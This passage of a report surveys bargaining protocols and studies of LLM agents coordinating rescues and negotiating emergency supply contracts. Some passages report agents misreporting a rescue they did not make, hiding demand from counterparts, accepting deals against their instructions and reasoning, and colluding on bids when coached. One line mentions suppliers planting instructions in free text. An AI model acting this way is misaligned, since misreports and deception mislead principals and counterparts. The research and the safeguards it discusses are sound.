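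The teams settle on the bridge because it has the highest product of the two savings. Rearranging the formula shows that the agent with the lower risk figure is always the one whose current offer has the lower product. That agent concedes each time until the teams reach the deal with the highest product, so the outcome is efficient.

This result depends on each team knowing the other's true values. A concession is defined by its value to the other side, so without those values a team could not tell whether a new offer was a concession. The result also depends on honesty. Suppose team 2 claims that the school, church and bridge would save it only 4, 6 and 10 minutes. The products become 120, 144 and 180, so the depot is chosen because its product, 200, is the highest. Team 2 now saves 25 minutes instead of 20, while team 1 saves 8 instead of 18. When teams lie like this, the only remaining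 guarantee is that the talks will end, because the number of deals is limited and every concession has to raise the value to the other side. Even this holds only if the teams stick to the same false figures throughout.

The rule has other weaknesses even when everyone is honest. If the two risk figures are equal just before agreement, both teams are supposed to concede, but either can do better by holding out while the other concedes. If both hold out, neither crosses. Endriss also describes a much simpler protocol, in which each side makes one proposal and the proposal with the higher product wins. It gives the same product, and neither side can gain by departing from it, so when the values are known, rounds of concessions would only use up time on a bad radio link.

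The rule's choice also doesn't depend on how many patients each team is travelling to. Suppose team 1 is travelling to 4 patients and team 2 to 40. Counting each minute once per patient multiplies every product in the table by the same number, so the bridge still has the highest product. A dispatcher who added up the minutes saved for all patients would choose the depot, which saves 1,032 minutes against 872 for the bridge.

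Bargaining in pairs can also miss the best arrangement for three teams. Suppose three crews are in a circle, each with its second-choice boat. Each crew most wants the boat on its left and least wants the one on its right. Any swap between two crews would give one of them its last choice, so that crew refuses. If all three pass their boats to the right at once, every crew gets its favourite. Endriss lists seven ways to define a concession to several parties, and under one of them the talks might never end.

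### Convoys across flooded ground

Bölöni, Khan and Turgut applied bargaining to travel through dangerous areas. Their map has safe areas that anyone can cross, dangerous areas that only convoys can cross, and areas closed to everyone. Each agent, which may represent a vehicle, a robot or a person on foot, tries to reach its own destination as early as possible. Two agents that meet can bargain over where and when to join, and where and when to part.

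The terms of an agreement are commitments of two kinds. A "before" commitment, B(L, t), is a promise to reach place L by time t. An "after" commitment, A(L, t), is a promise not to leave L before t. Suppose a truck wants to join a convoy at a bridge at 10:20. The truck accepts B(bridge, 10:20) and the convoy accepts A(bridge, 10:20), so the convoy will still be there if the truck is on time. The convoy also accepts B(hospital, 11:00), a promise to reach the hospital, where the truck will leave the convoy, by 11:00.

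One agent leads the convoy, negotiates with newcomers, and has to find a route that keeps every commitment already made. A "before" commitment is stronger the earlier its time is, and an "after" commitment is stronger the later its time is. Any route that meets the stronger commitment also meets the weaker one, so the leader can drop the weaker one.

A newcomer to a convoy prefers a late meeting time, which gives it a margin for delays, and a guaranteed early arrival. The convoy prefers to leave the meeting point early and promise a late arrival, which gives it time to pick up others. It also prefers newcomers to join and leave at places where it has already promised to stop. These interests conflict even when both teams are on rescue missions and neither is selfish in the ordinary sense.

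The agents can only judge an offer by recalculating their whole route, and a map contains far too many possible meeting points to try them all. Bölöni and colleagues therefore limit the talks to a set of offer points:

- places where the agent or the convoy has already promised to be
- the ends of their routes, the points where a route enters or leaves a danger area, and the points where the two routes cross
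- extra points along each route, so that no gap is longer than a chosen distance
- points on parallel lines to the left and right of the route, at multiples of the same distance

A shorter distance gives the agents more choice but also more routes to calculate. The agents then exchange a fixed set of messages. A convoy broadcasts its presence, a newcomer sends an offer, and the convoy accepts it or replies with its own terms. After an acceptance, the newcomer confirms and ends any other talks. Either side can withdraw before the newcomer confirms.

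The researchers tested the model on a satellite image of flooded New Orleans, covering 2 by 3.2 kilometres. The agents moved at walking pace and could exchange messages within 200 metres. In the first run, two agents came within range and made four offers. The first three failed because the agent receiving the offer could not reach the meeting point in time. Agent 2 accepted the fourth, which cut its remaining journey from 47 minutes to 39. Agent 1 gained much less, as its remaining journey fell to 31.4 minutes from about 33, judging by its start time and speed.

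In the second run, with four agents, agents 1 and 3 could not find a deal that got either of them to its destination sooner. Agent 1 then joined agent 2, and agent 4 joined them while they were crossing the danger area. Agent 3 continued alone.

These two runs show that the protocol can produce workable convoys, but they do not show how often it would succeed. The researchers did not compare it with a central planner or a simpler rule, and they assumed that agents keep their promises and know where the danger is. A team that waits at the edge of a flood for a partner who never comes could be worse off than if it had gone around. A convoy that splits early can also strand its last member. Bölöni and colleagues suggest allowing early splits only if everyone gains, or penalizing those who leave. Agents with more computing power can find better deals, so a well-equipped agency might save time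 at the expense of a volunteer crew.

The offered meeting points were between 0.7 and 1.3 minutes away, and the software took 1.2 seconds to prepare and deliver a message. A team leader who had to approve every offer would have missed many of them. She could instead set limits on the agent's authority before leaving, such as a maximum detour or a ban on certain streets, and let it negotiate within them.

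### LLM agents against simple rules

The convoy protocol cannot express a warning such as "the bridge is open, but the nurse says the far side is under water". An LLM agent could read such a warning and change its plans. Most tests so far make little use of this ability, because they supply the facts in structured form and score the agents on problems that ordinary software can also solve.

Silva and Macharet (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?*, put teams of LLM agents in simulated buildings. Every agent knew the layout, where each victim was, whether they needed help urgently, and whether they needed water, food or medicine. The agents carried limited supplies and messaged each other after every action. The researchers compared them with agents that followed a fixed rule, under which each agent went to the victim whose needs it could meet most fully, preferred nearer victims,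 and skipped anyone whom a closer teammate could fully help.

The rule rescued 34 victims, apparently out of 35. The best of the eight language models averaged 28.5 and the worst 20. Some agents chose victims who needed supplies they were not carrying, got lost, or ended the mission while people were still waiting. In one run, an agent wrongly believed that it had helped a victim. If an agent in a Contract Net reported such a mistaken success, the manager would not announce the task again, so no other agent would come.

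The LLM agents reached urgent victims in fewer steps than the rule did. This advantage may reflect how the researchers wrote the rule, which used urgency only to break ties. A different rule could put urgent victims first.

Agents sometimes have to avoid clashes without time to negotiate. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested this with two to six simulated robots on a grid, each of which had to reach a different goal. The robots each ranked the goals and exchanged rankings once. When two or more chose the same goal, each separately used its own copy of the same language model to decide which robot should get it. If the copies disagreed, they tried once more, and if they still disagreed, the software chose at random.

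One of the paper's examples shows how the choice of robot affects the team's finishing time. Robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both aim for G. A fixed rule that favours the lower-numbered robot gives G to robot 1 and leaves H to robot 2, so the team finishes after 8 steps. If both robots name robot 2 for G instead, robot 1 goes to H and the team finishes after 5 steps.

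The researchers ran seven models on 100 maps, five times each, which produced 8,511 conflicts. They measured the average number of steps until the last robot arrived. The best possible assignment averaged 13.17 steps. A greedy method, in which each robot takes its nearest goal and the robot with the lower number wins any clash, averaged 16.11. In the table, the number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

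| Model | Copies agree at first try | Steps, lower number wins | Steps, copies choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

For every model, letting the copies choose worked better on average than favouring the lower number. The two Gemma models came close to the optimum, while both Llama models still did worse than the greedy method. Qwen's copies nearly always agreed, but the model ranked the goals so badly that it caused more than twice as many conflicts as either Gemma model.

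However, the robots did not need a language model for this problem. There are only 720 ways to assign the goals to six robots, and Sinishaw and colleagues found the optimum by trying them all. Each robot had the full table of distances, so with a shared rule for ties, all six could have done the same calculation and reached the same assignment without exchanging rankings. The high agreement also came from using identical copies of one model, which had the information that they were identical. A fire service and a hospital with software from different suppliers could not rely on having matching models.

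Rescue teams rarely all have the same facts, so they must exchange information before they can divide the work. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of three agents that had to divide ten tasks. Each agent saw its own resources and only part of a shared pool. They talked for up to six rounds before a leader made the final decision. The researchers scored each plan as a percentage of the best possible value and gave zero to any plan that used more resources than the group had. The agents could sometimes use a solver, a program that calculates the best plan from the figures it receives. For comparison, a single agent received all the facts and decided at once.

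| Model | Three agents talk | Three agents with solver | One agent with all facts | One agent with all facts and solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80 | 76 | 92 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 81 | 80 | 89 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 64 | 59 | 63 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50 | 68 | 41 | 45 |

The solver greatly helped DeepSeek but not GPT-5.1. In GPT-5.1's groups, the solver's last plan would have scored almost 97 on average, but the agents never adopted it unchanged and ended up with 76. Weaker models instead misjudged the group's resources, so the solver calculated a good plan for the wrong situation. A designer could require agents to follow the solver unless they can point to an error in its inputs. That would help with GPT-5.1's failure but not with the weaker models' mistakes.

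Discussion helped catch some mistakes. In one case, a single agent with all the facts noted that three kitchen jobs would take a worker seven hours when only six were available, then assigned them anyway. When three agents discussed the same problem, agents rejected plans that broke their own limits. When Wang and colleagues gave all the facts to each of three agents and let them talk, GPT-5.1 with the solver scored 99. Most of the shortfall in its groups therefore came from having to piece the facts together.

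Several developers use a language model for part of the work and leave the assignment of resources to other software. *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026) describes a search system in which a language model estimates where missing people are likely to have gone and an optimiser assigns drones to areas. When the model assigned the drones directly, 52.1% of its answers included places that nobody could enter. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026), a language model directs a rescue team but leaves some of the coordination to established protocols. A competing system that did not divide the work this way had a rescue rate of only 32.5%. It often sent its fast aircraft to escort people who had already been found, which left less capacity for searching.

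A rule written for one kind of job can fail badly on another, and a language model may adapt better. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) reports that a system using the older GPT-4 succeeded in 71% of cases on tasks that can require several robots, while rule-based allocation succeeded in 14%. Another system in the survey succeeded in 97.5% of simulated tasks when robots reported their progress and failures to a central language model, but in 75% when the researchers removed the record of what had already happened.

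The models in the first two tests were small. Silva and Macharet used models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and Sinishaw and colleagues used models with roughly 3 to 14 billion. A team could run many of them on its own computer, which is useful when a disaster cuts the internet connection. But they are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Wang and colleagues turned off the internal reasoning of the larger models they tested. Current models may well avoid most of these errors in navigation and arithmetic. Even so, when a problem is already stated in numbers, an agent can at best match the solver. Better models would help more with the work that comes before the solver, such as finding out which road is open and getting another team to say what it has.

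### A stadium of 13,000 simulated people

Evacuation planners also use LLM agents to simulate crowds. Each agent represents a person in the crowd and does not act on anyone's behalf. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked for 16 months with a university's emergency preparedness team, mainly with five of its staff, and eventually built a model of the university's graduation ceremony in a stadium. GPT-4.1 decided where each simulated person wanted to go and wrote their messages to friends and family, while fixed rules moved them through the stadium and kept them from colliding.

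The team reached this design through a series of versions, and the planners' objections shaped each new one.

| Version | Simulated people | How the planners responded |
|---|---|---|
| Students discuss a lockdown notice online | 100 | Doubted its use, because nobody could check it against real behaviour |
| Students leave a simplified stadium | 500 | Missed aisles, bottlenecks, volunteers and people with disabilities |
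| Students leave a detailed stadium | 3,000 | Used recordings to train volunteers |
| Students and families leave together | About 13,000 | Said it matched an ordinary departure |

The subject was deliberately changed after the first version because rumours spread partly in private chats that the planners could not see, whereas they could watch people leave a graduation every year. Once the planners trusted the simulation of an ordinary departure, they were willing to try it on bad weather and bomb threats. Seeing a flawed version also led them to share knowledge they had not mentioned in interviews. One planner saw everyone moving at the same speed and asked about people who would need a ramp.

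The third version showed crowds colliding on the inner routes well before reaching the exits, because students were heading for distant ones. This helped the planners decide where to place volunteers. In August 2025, the team compared several changes by how long it took 80% of the crowd to leave. In a severe-weather scenario, opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut this time by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference. One planner suggested another exit behind the stage, but the team dropped the idea because it did less well in the simulation.

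The planners adopted separate procedures for different types of emergency. They also began training volunteers to direct nearby and distant groups when a threat affects one part of the stadium. The north-west exit was sent for a feasibility review. Nobody gave the simulation authority over evacuations, and in a bomb threat the local police would take over much of the decision-making.

A simulated crowd can look realistic to experts and still be badly wrong. In late April 2025, the planners found the 3,000-student version credible enough to use in training for the May ceremony. At the ceremony, Li and colleagues saw that more than half of those present were family and friends, whom the simulation had left out. They also saw that the worst congestion formed where students went to find their families and friends. An evacuation order based on the simulation could have sent students away from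 their families and into a crowd walking the other way.

The later match with reality is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers watched the May ceremony, rebuilt the simulation to include what they had seen, and in June asked the planners whether it resembled their experience. The simulated crowd took about 20 minutes to leave, as the real one had. Because the real crowd left peacefully, the comparison tests the layout, the walking speeds and the tendency of families to regroup, but gives almost no information on what frightened people would do after hearing about a bomb. That part of the simulation depends on what GPT-4.1 generates, and no one has compared it with a real emergency.

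The advice also depends on where the danger is. The north-west exit helped in both the weather and the bomb scenarios, except when the bomb was near that exit. An agent that ordered everyone towards the exit with the best average result could send them towards the threat.

Li and colleagues did not test whether any of the changes made people safer. They suggest measuring whether volunteers trained with the simulation act differently in drills. Before the next graduation, the university could also record the simulation's forecast, with that year's seating and attendance, and compare the forecast with how the crowd leaves.

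## Bargaining over supply contracts with private information

Unlike most of the simulated rescue agents, a hospital and a supplier do not share a goal, because the hospital wants a low price and the supplier wants a high one. Each also has private information that would help the other. The hospital knows how many patients it expects, and the supplier knows its costs. Economists have studied this kind of bargaining for decades, so researchers can compare LLM agents' behaviour with the strategies recommended in economic theory.

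### A buyer who knows the demand and a seller who doesn't

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between LLM agents over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Demand is either high, around 80 units, or low, around 40. The buyer knows which, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns to make offers, with a message attached, for up to ten rounds. Without a deal, both get nothing. Their profits are:

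- Buyer: $60 × expected sales − payment
- Seller: payment − $30 × quantity

When demand is high, the best order is 80 units. Demand varies a little, so the buyer expects to sell about 76 of them for $4,561. All 80 cost $2,400 to make, which leaves a surplus of about $2,161. A payment of $3,480 would split the surplus evenly. When demand is low, the best order is 40 units and the surplus is only about $961.

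The seller would like to charge more to a buyer with high demand, so that buyer has a reason to hide its demand. A buyer with low demand has a reason to prove it, for instance by ordering so little that a buyer with high demand would not copy the offer. The incentive to hide high demand is the reverse of the one in the oxygen depot example, so the same hospital could overstate its need to a relief depot while understating it to a supplier.

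Liang and Xu use a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as their benchmark, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability when the other side moves. When the buyer makes the first offer, the offer reveals the true demand, and the seller accepts it. When the seller makes the first offer, only a high-demand buyer would accept it. A refusal therefore reveals low demand, and the buyer's counteroffer settles the deal in round two. In equilibrium, deals take an average of 1.25 rounds across the conditions tested.

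The agents' instructions contained the profit formulas and the probabilities but not this strategy. Liang and Xu tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| | Top models | Middle models | Weakest models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 100% |
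| Average rounds | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible surplus created | 98.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Share left after the cost of delay | 65.3% | 68.0% | 65.4% | 96.4% |
| Deals that lost money for one side | 0.0% | 0.6% | 19.2% | 0% |

### Slow deals and loss-making deals

The agents nearly always reached a deal close to the best one, but they took more than twice as many rounds as the theory requires. Liang and Xu accounted for the delay by multiplying each side's profit by a discount factor for every round after the first. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in round three is worth 81% of the same deal in round one. Across their four combinations of factors, ranging from 0.4 to 0.9, delay alone eliminated 21% to 34% of the possible surplus.

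Part of the delay came from sellers who did not use their opening offer to find out what the buyer knew. On average they proposed about 60 units, which was halfway between the two likely orders and matched neither. Buyers followed the theory more closely. Based on Liang and Xu's coding of the buyers' private reasoning, high-demand buyers pretended to have low demand in about 14% of their turns, compared with 1% for buyers whose demand really was low.

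The delay matters more if the buyer could lose the supplies between rounds. Liang and Xu describe their discounting as a stress test, but in the spring of 2020 a seller's masks could go to another state while a buyer was still thinking. If the chance of that is 10% a round, a buyer who closes in round three instead of round one will lose the masks 19% of the time. LLM agents can exchange offers in seconds, but if an official has to approve every offer, each round could take hours and the risk would be far higher.

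A simpler failure was agreeing to a loss. Agents had instructions never to accept a negative profit, but one side did in 138 deals. The buyer paid more than it could expect to earn in 109 of them, and the seller sold below cost in the other 29. GPT-4o-mini made or accepted such deals in 36% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20%. Neither model reasons at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason, and its rate was 2.9%, although Liang and Xu also placed it in the weakest group.

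Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, found the same mistake in a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, which they ran at low reasoning effort. In 13 of 270 price negotiations, the model tried to accept an offer that would have lost it money. In 11 of these, it recommended rejecting the offer in its own written explanation. The experiment's software blocked all 13 deals.

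Liang and Xu recommend a similar automatic check on every contract for weaker models. A reseller can do this easily with software that compares the payment with expected revenue. A hospital has no resale price for a ventilator, so someone would have to set its reservation value beforehand. The software that signs the contract should then enforce that value, because an instruction in the prompt isn't enough.

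### Who gets the surplus

A hospital that needs oxygen tonight is less able to wait than its supplier, and in theory it gets a much worse deal as a result. In Liang and Xu's game, the equilibrium gave the buyer 13% of the surplus when the buyer was the impatient side and 91% when the seller was. LLM buyers got 40% and 71%, respectively. These splits were closer to even, so the impatient side did better than in equilibrium. An urgent buyer might therefore do better against an LLM seller than against a perfectly rational one, though the supplier could switch to software that bargains harder.

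Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience, but the four factors in their calculation together explained only 15% of all the variation. The calculation also left out which company made the model, which made a large difference. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. With Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, buyers got 91%.

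A seller using Qwen3-Max would have kept only 34% of the surplus against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 21% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, even though Qwen3-Max is a strong model. Of two OpenAI models, however, the stronger did get the larger share. These percentages will change with each new version, so an agency would have to test the specific pair of models that will bargain.

A hospital might tell its agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time. Liang and Xu tested this kind of instruction by varying the patience in the instructions while keeping fixed how much delay actually hurt the principal. When delay did fairly little harm, five of the nine models did better as buyers if their instructions made them *less* patient than their principal. When delay did more harm, the best setting differed from model to model. These results are weak evidence about bluffing, because both agents were given the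 false figure as a fact. A real supplier would not be given it as a fact, and could learn from the news that the hospital was full.

Agents also don't need much conversation to reach a deal. When Liang and Xu allowed them to exchange only numbers, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and the surplus created from 95.4% to 92.8%. For standard goods, an agency might accept that loss to stop suppliers from using free text to make false claims or plant instructions.

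### Similar totals from different bargaining

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM agents with 216 people. Groups of three traded coloured chips. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. If one player values blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, both can gain when the first sells them to the second for green chips. The people received their gains in real money. The researchers then gave the same starting chips and values to groups of LLM agents and groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for the game.

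A Bayesian agent starts by considering every value the other players could place on their chips. It works out what each possible trade would earn and how likely someone is to accept it, then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain. It then learns from the answer. If a player refuses to give four red chips for four green ones, the agent rules out every value below $0.50 for that player's red chips, since a player with such a value would have profited from the trade.

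In the three-colour version of the game, groups of people achieved 59% of the highest possible surplus, and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. Across the versions of the game, Bayesian agents achieved 74–80% and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42–45%.

The people and the LLM agents traded differently, although GPT-4o could have replaced the people judging by the totals alone. The people mostly offered one chip for one chip, which others often refused. The LLM agents offered up to five chips for one, sometimes at a loss, and other LLM agents usually accepted. These generous trades also used up chips that the agents needed later. In one game, a player swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn another player offered ten for ten, worth $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left. A hospital that trades away its spare gloves can likewise have too few left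 when a better offer comes.

No group mixed people, LLM agents and Bayesian agents, so the results don't show what happens when a generous agent meets a hard bargainer. In a group of generous agents, one agent's loss is another's gain, so the losses don't lower the group's total. Against a Bayesian agent that asks for more than it gives, the generous agent would probably take all the losses. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer models may bargain differently. An agency testing a newer model should still look at the individual offers and at what its own side gained.

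### When agents see each other's values

Private information causes problems in both games, and the obvious solution is to share it. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They varied only what the agents knew about each other, not the markets or the rules. At the lowest level of information, an agent knew only its own values. At the middle level, it also had coarse information about the other side, such as which goods that side preferred. At the highest level, it knew the other side's exact values. All agents had instructions to maximise their own gain.

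Suppose hospital A has three crates of gloves and one of masks, and hospital B has one crate of gloves and three of masks. These values are invented but are within the range that the researchers used:

| | Value of a crate of gloves | Value of a crate of masks |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 45 | 55 |
| Hospital B | 95 | 5 |

If they swap three crates for three, A gains 3 × (55 − 45) = 30 and B gains 3 × (95 − 5) = 270, for a total of 300. If A knows only that B prefers gloves, an equal swap is an obvious proposal, because A can be sure that both sides gain. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would give up all three crates of masks for one crate of gloves. In that trade, A gains 165 − 45 = 120 and B gains 95 − 15 = 80. A's gain is four times as large, but the total falls to 200, and two crates of gloves stay with the hospital that needs them less.

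The table shows how much of the maximum gain the agents achieved in some of the tests.

| Market | Model | Coarse information | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Trade in two goods | GPT-5.1 | 97% | 88% |
| Trade in two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Trade in two goods | GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |
| Trade in ten goods | GPT-5.1 | 64% | 80% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
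| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already traded two goods almost perfectly with coarse information, so exact values could mainly help them haggle. Exact values helped Sonnet and Luna, which had been missing good trades. With ten goods, there are far more possible exchanges to search, and nine of the ten models did better with exact values.

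The largest losses came in the auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price and could not revise it. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. For example, an item might be worth 90 to a buyer and cost a seller 40. If neither knows exactly how much the other can afford to give up, the buyer might bid 80 and the seller might ask 50, and they trade at 65. If both know, the buyer may bid 50 and the seller may ask 80, and they don't trade.

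When values were exact, sellers asked for prices further above their costs with every model, and buyers bid further below their values with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. Nine of the ten models achieved less in total. The loss was largest where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain. This is worrying for emergencies, since a ventilator can be worth far more to a full hospital than it cost to make.

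When one buyer and one seller negotiated a price with six messages allowed, exact values raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100% but made its agreements very lopsided. On a scale from 0 for a completely one-sided split to 1 for an even one, the average score among Grok's agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. A single deal that scored 0.17 would give one side about 96% of the surplus, though many hospitals would still accept it if the alternative were no oxygen.

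The share also depended on who could make the last offer. When GPT-5.1 agents knew each other's exact values and could send only two messages, one offer and one reply, sellers got 97% of the surplus if they made the offer and 0.4% if the buyer did. With six messages, the figures were 75% and 33%. Liang and Xu suggest that firms cap the number of rounds to prevent delay, but a tight cap also gives great power to whoever makes the final offer. An agency that sets one should therefore try to reserve that offer for itself.

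### Should agencies share all their data in a crisis?

Emergency agencies are often told to share their data, and in 2020 a lack of shared data caused harm. Erdogan and colleagues' results are consistent with this advice, but they suggest that who receives the data matters as much as the data itself.

The study also tested a mediator in 30 of its two-good markets. A third copy of the model, told to maximise the total gain, proposed one trade, which both agents could accept or reject. With everyone's exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum for all four models tested. When the two agents negotiated directly, all four models did better with coarse information. The mediator had a different goal and followed different rules, so the comparison can't show how much difference it made who received the data. Between the two complete arrangements, though, the results favour sending exact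 values to a mediator and only rankings to the negotiators.

The agents in the trading game could always see each other's inventories, so the losses came from revealing how much each side valued the goods. Hospitals could therefore publish what they have and what they most lack, and disclose their reservation values only to a mediator. With many kinds of goods, sharing exact values could be worthwhile even without a mediator, but the ten-good result rests on only six basic markets, each run twice with the names of the goods swapped.

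The experiment also left out the hardest part of data sharing, because all the disclosed values were true. Hospitals could inflate the values they report to a mediator, just as they could inflate their claims on the oxygen depot, so somebody would have to check the reports. Agents that put the total gain first might handle exact values without harm, but the way states bid against each other for masks in 2020 gives little reason to expect that from agents working for separate budgets.

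### Bidding for shares of one stock

An agency with a single stock to divide could let hospitals bid for shares of it. The Kelly mechanism, which the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed for dividing capacity on a communications network, does this with one formula. Each party's share of the stock is its bid divided by the sum of all bids, and everyone pays what they bid. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, write a party's payoff as

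πᵢ = Uᵢ(C × xᵢ / X) − xᵢ

where C is the size of the stock, xᵢ is the party's bid, X is the sum of all bids and Uᵢ is the value of its share to that party.

The depot in the earlier example has 100 units of oxygen. Hospital A needs 80 units and can afford up to $400 for each. Hospital B is richer and would pay up to $600 for each of the 60 units it needs. If each hospital chooses its best bid given the other's, A bids $9,600 and B bids $14,400. The bids total $24,000 for 100 units, so the price is $240 a unit.

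| | Need | Bid | Units received | Need met | Units under the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 80 | $9,600 | 40 | 50% | 57 |
| Hospital B | 60 | $14,400 | 60 | 100% | 43 |

B gets all the oxygen it needs and A gets half of what it needs. No other division has a higher total value in dollars, because each unit B can use is worth $600 to B and $400 to A. In general, bidders who account for their own effect on the price can reduce the total value, but never below three quarters of the maximum. Because value here is measured by what the hospitals can pay, this guarantee does not protect A's patients, who may need the oxygen just as badly.

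The agency could hand out bidding credits in proportion to need so that wealth no longer affects the allocation. If the credits had no other use, every hospital would bid all of them. The shares would then be the same as under the proportional rule, and the agency would again have to check hospitals' claims about their need.

Under this formula, bidders also gain by keeping their bids low together. If both hospitals cut their bids to a tenth, B pays $1,440 and A pays $960, and each still gets the same oxygen. Yao and colleagues tested whether LLM agents running on Google's Gemini Pro would find such an arrangement without talking to each other. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit settled on the ordinary competitive bids. Those told to maximise total profit over several rounds changed their moves slowly, and the outcome depended on their random opening moves.

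The agents cooperated when the prompt coached them to. The prompt included an explanation that cutting all bids by the same factor would save everyone money, a goal of keeping bids low, and instructions to match a low bid and punish a high one. In one run, two agents that had each bid 0.5 soon dropped to 0.1 and 0.2. In the three ten-round trials shown, the agents moved towards the outcome with the highest joint profit. This shows that LLM agents can carry out a plan to hold bids down, but it is weak evidence that they would form such a plan by themselves.

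Groups of agents that could see only the sum of all bids behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome. In a related game about how much to produce, cooperation broke down when the agents' valuations differed widely, as they might between a rich and a poor hospital, and it declined in the last rounds.

Low bids save hospitals money, which may be acceptable if a public agency owns the oxygen. But the arrangement can collapse suddenly. If A raises its bid from $960 to $5,000 while B stays at $1,440, A gets about 78 units and B gets only 22 of the 60 it needs. B's agent might punish A in the next round, as the coached agents had instructions to do, but that would only move the shortage back to A's patients. An agency that used this mechanism should at least guarantee each hospital a minimum amount, whatever the bids.

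### What companies already let agents sign

Companies have used negotiating agents for several years, mainly for purchases too small to justify a buyer's time. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and that about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. Walmart had a chatbot negotiate with people at the suppliers, so experience with such systems doesn't show how two agents would negotiate with each other.

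PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using AI negotiators at scale to make binding contracts, and that rules for governing the agents had not kept pace. It also describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which warm agents consistently did better than ruthless ones. Other agents routinely walked away from one that was instructed to care only about winning. In an emergency, a buyer whose agent behaved that way could lose a supply of masks while trying to save a few dollars on each.

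Pactum, which sells AI negotiating agents, reports in its *Autonomous Procurement Platform* that the agents have completed more than 2,500 negotiations for the manufacturer Honeywell and handled nearly $500 million of its spending. Across thousands of suppliers, it reports an agreement rate of 68%, an average gain of 3% and 35 extra days to pay. These figures come from the vendor, lack a comparison group and reflect routine business, where a buyer who fails to agree can usually carry on under the old terms. In an emergency, a hospital that failed to agree with a third of its oxygen suppliers could be in serious trouble, and a small mask maker that waited another month for payment might not be able to buy material for the next order.

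Companies vary how much they delegate. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, describe three stages:

- *Assisted.* The software drafts terms and flags risks, but people negotiate.
- *Semi-autonomous.* The agent can accept approved clauses or move the price within set limits, and people keep the important decisions. At Maersk, an expert approves the final agreement.
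- *Fully autonomous.* The agent completes the deal within its limits. Walmart allows this when it restocks frequently bought goods with low profit margins.

Pactum's customers can also set approval thresholds above which the agent must refer a deal to a person. Pactum's agents keep a full record of what they do and will not commit beyond their authority, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). Liang and Xu suggest further controls, including a final-offer procedure for urgent contracts and rules for passing stalled talks to a person.

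A price limit is harder to set for an emergency than for a routine purchase. Suppose a state had given its agent a limit of $4 a mask in January 2020. The agent could have bought early and cheaply, as Washington State did, but once prices doubled it would have bought nothing. A limit that rose automatically with the market would have let the agent keep buying, but it would also have let it join the bidding war with no ceiling. The agent could instead alert an official as soon as market prices passed the limit, provided that someone with the authority to raise it was on duty. The official should keep the new limit from suppliers, because a supplier that knows the most a buyer can pay has little reason to accept less.

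## Agents trading real goods for people

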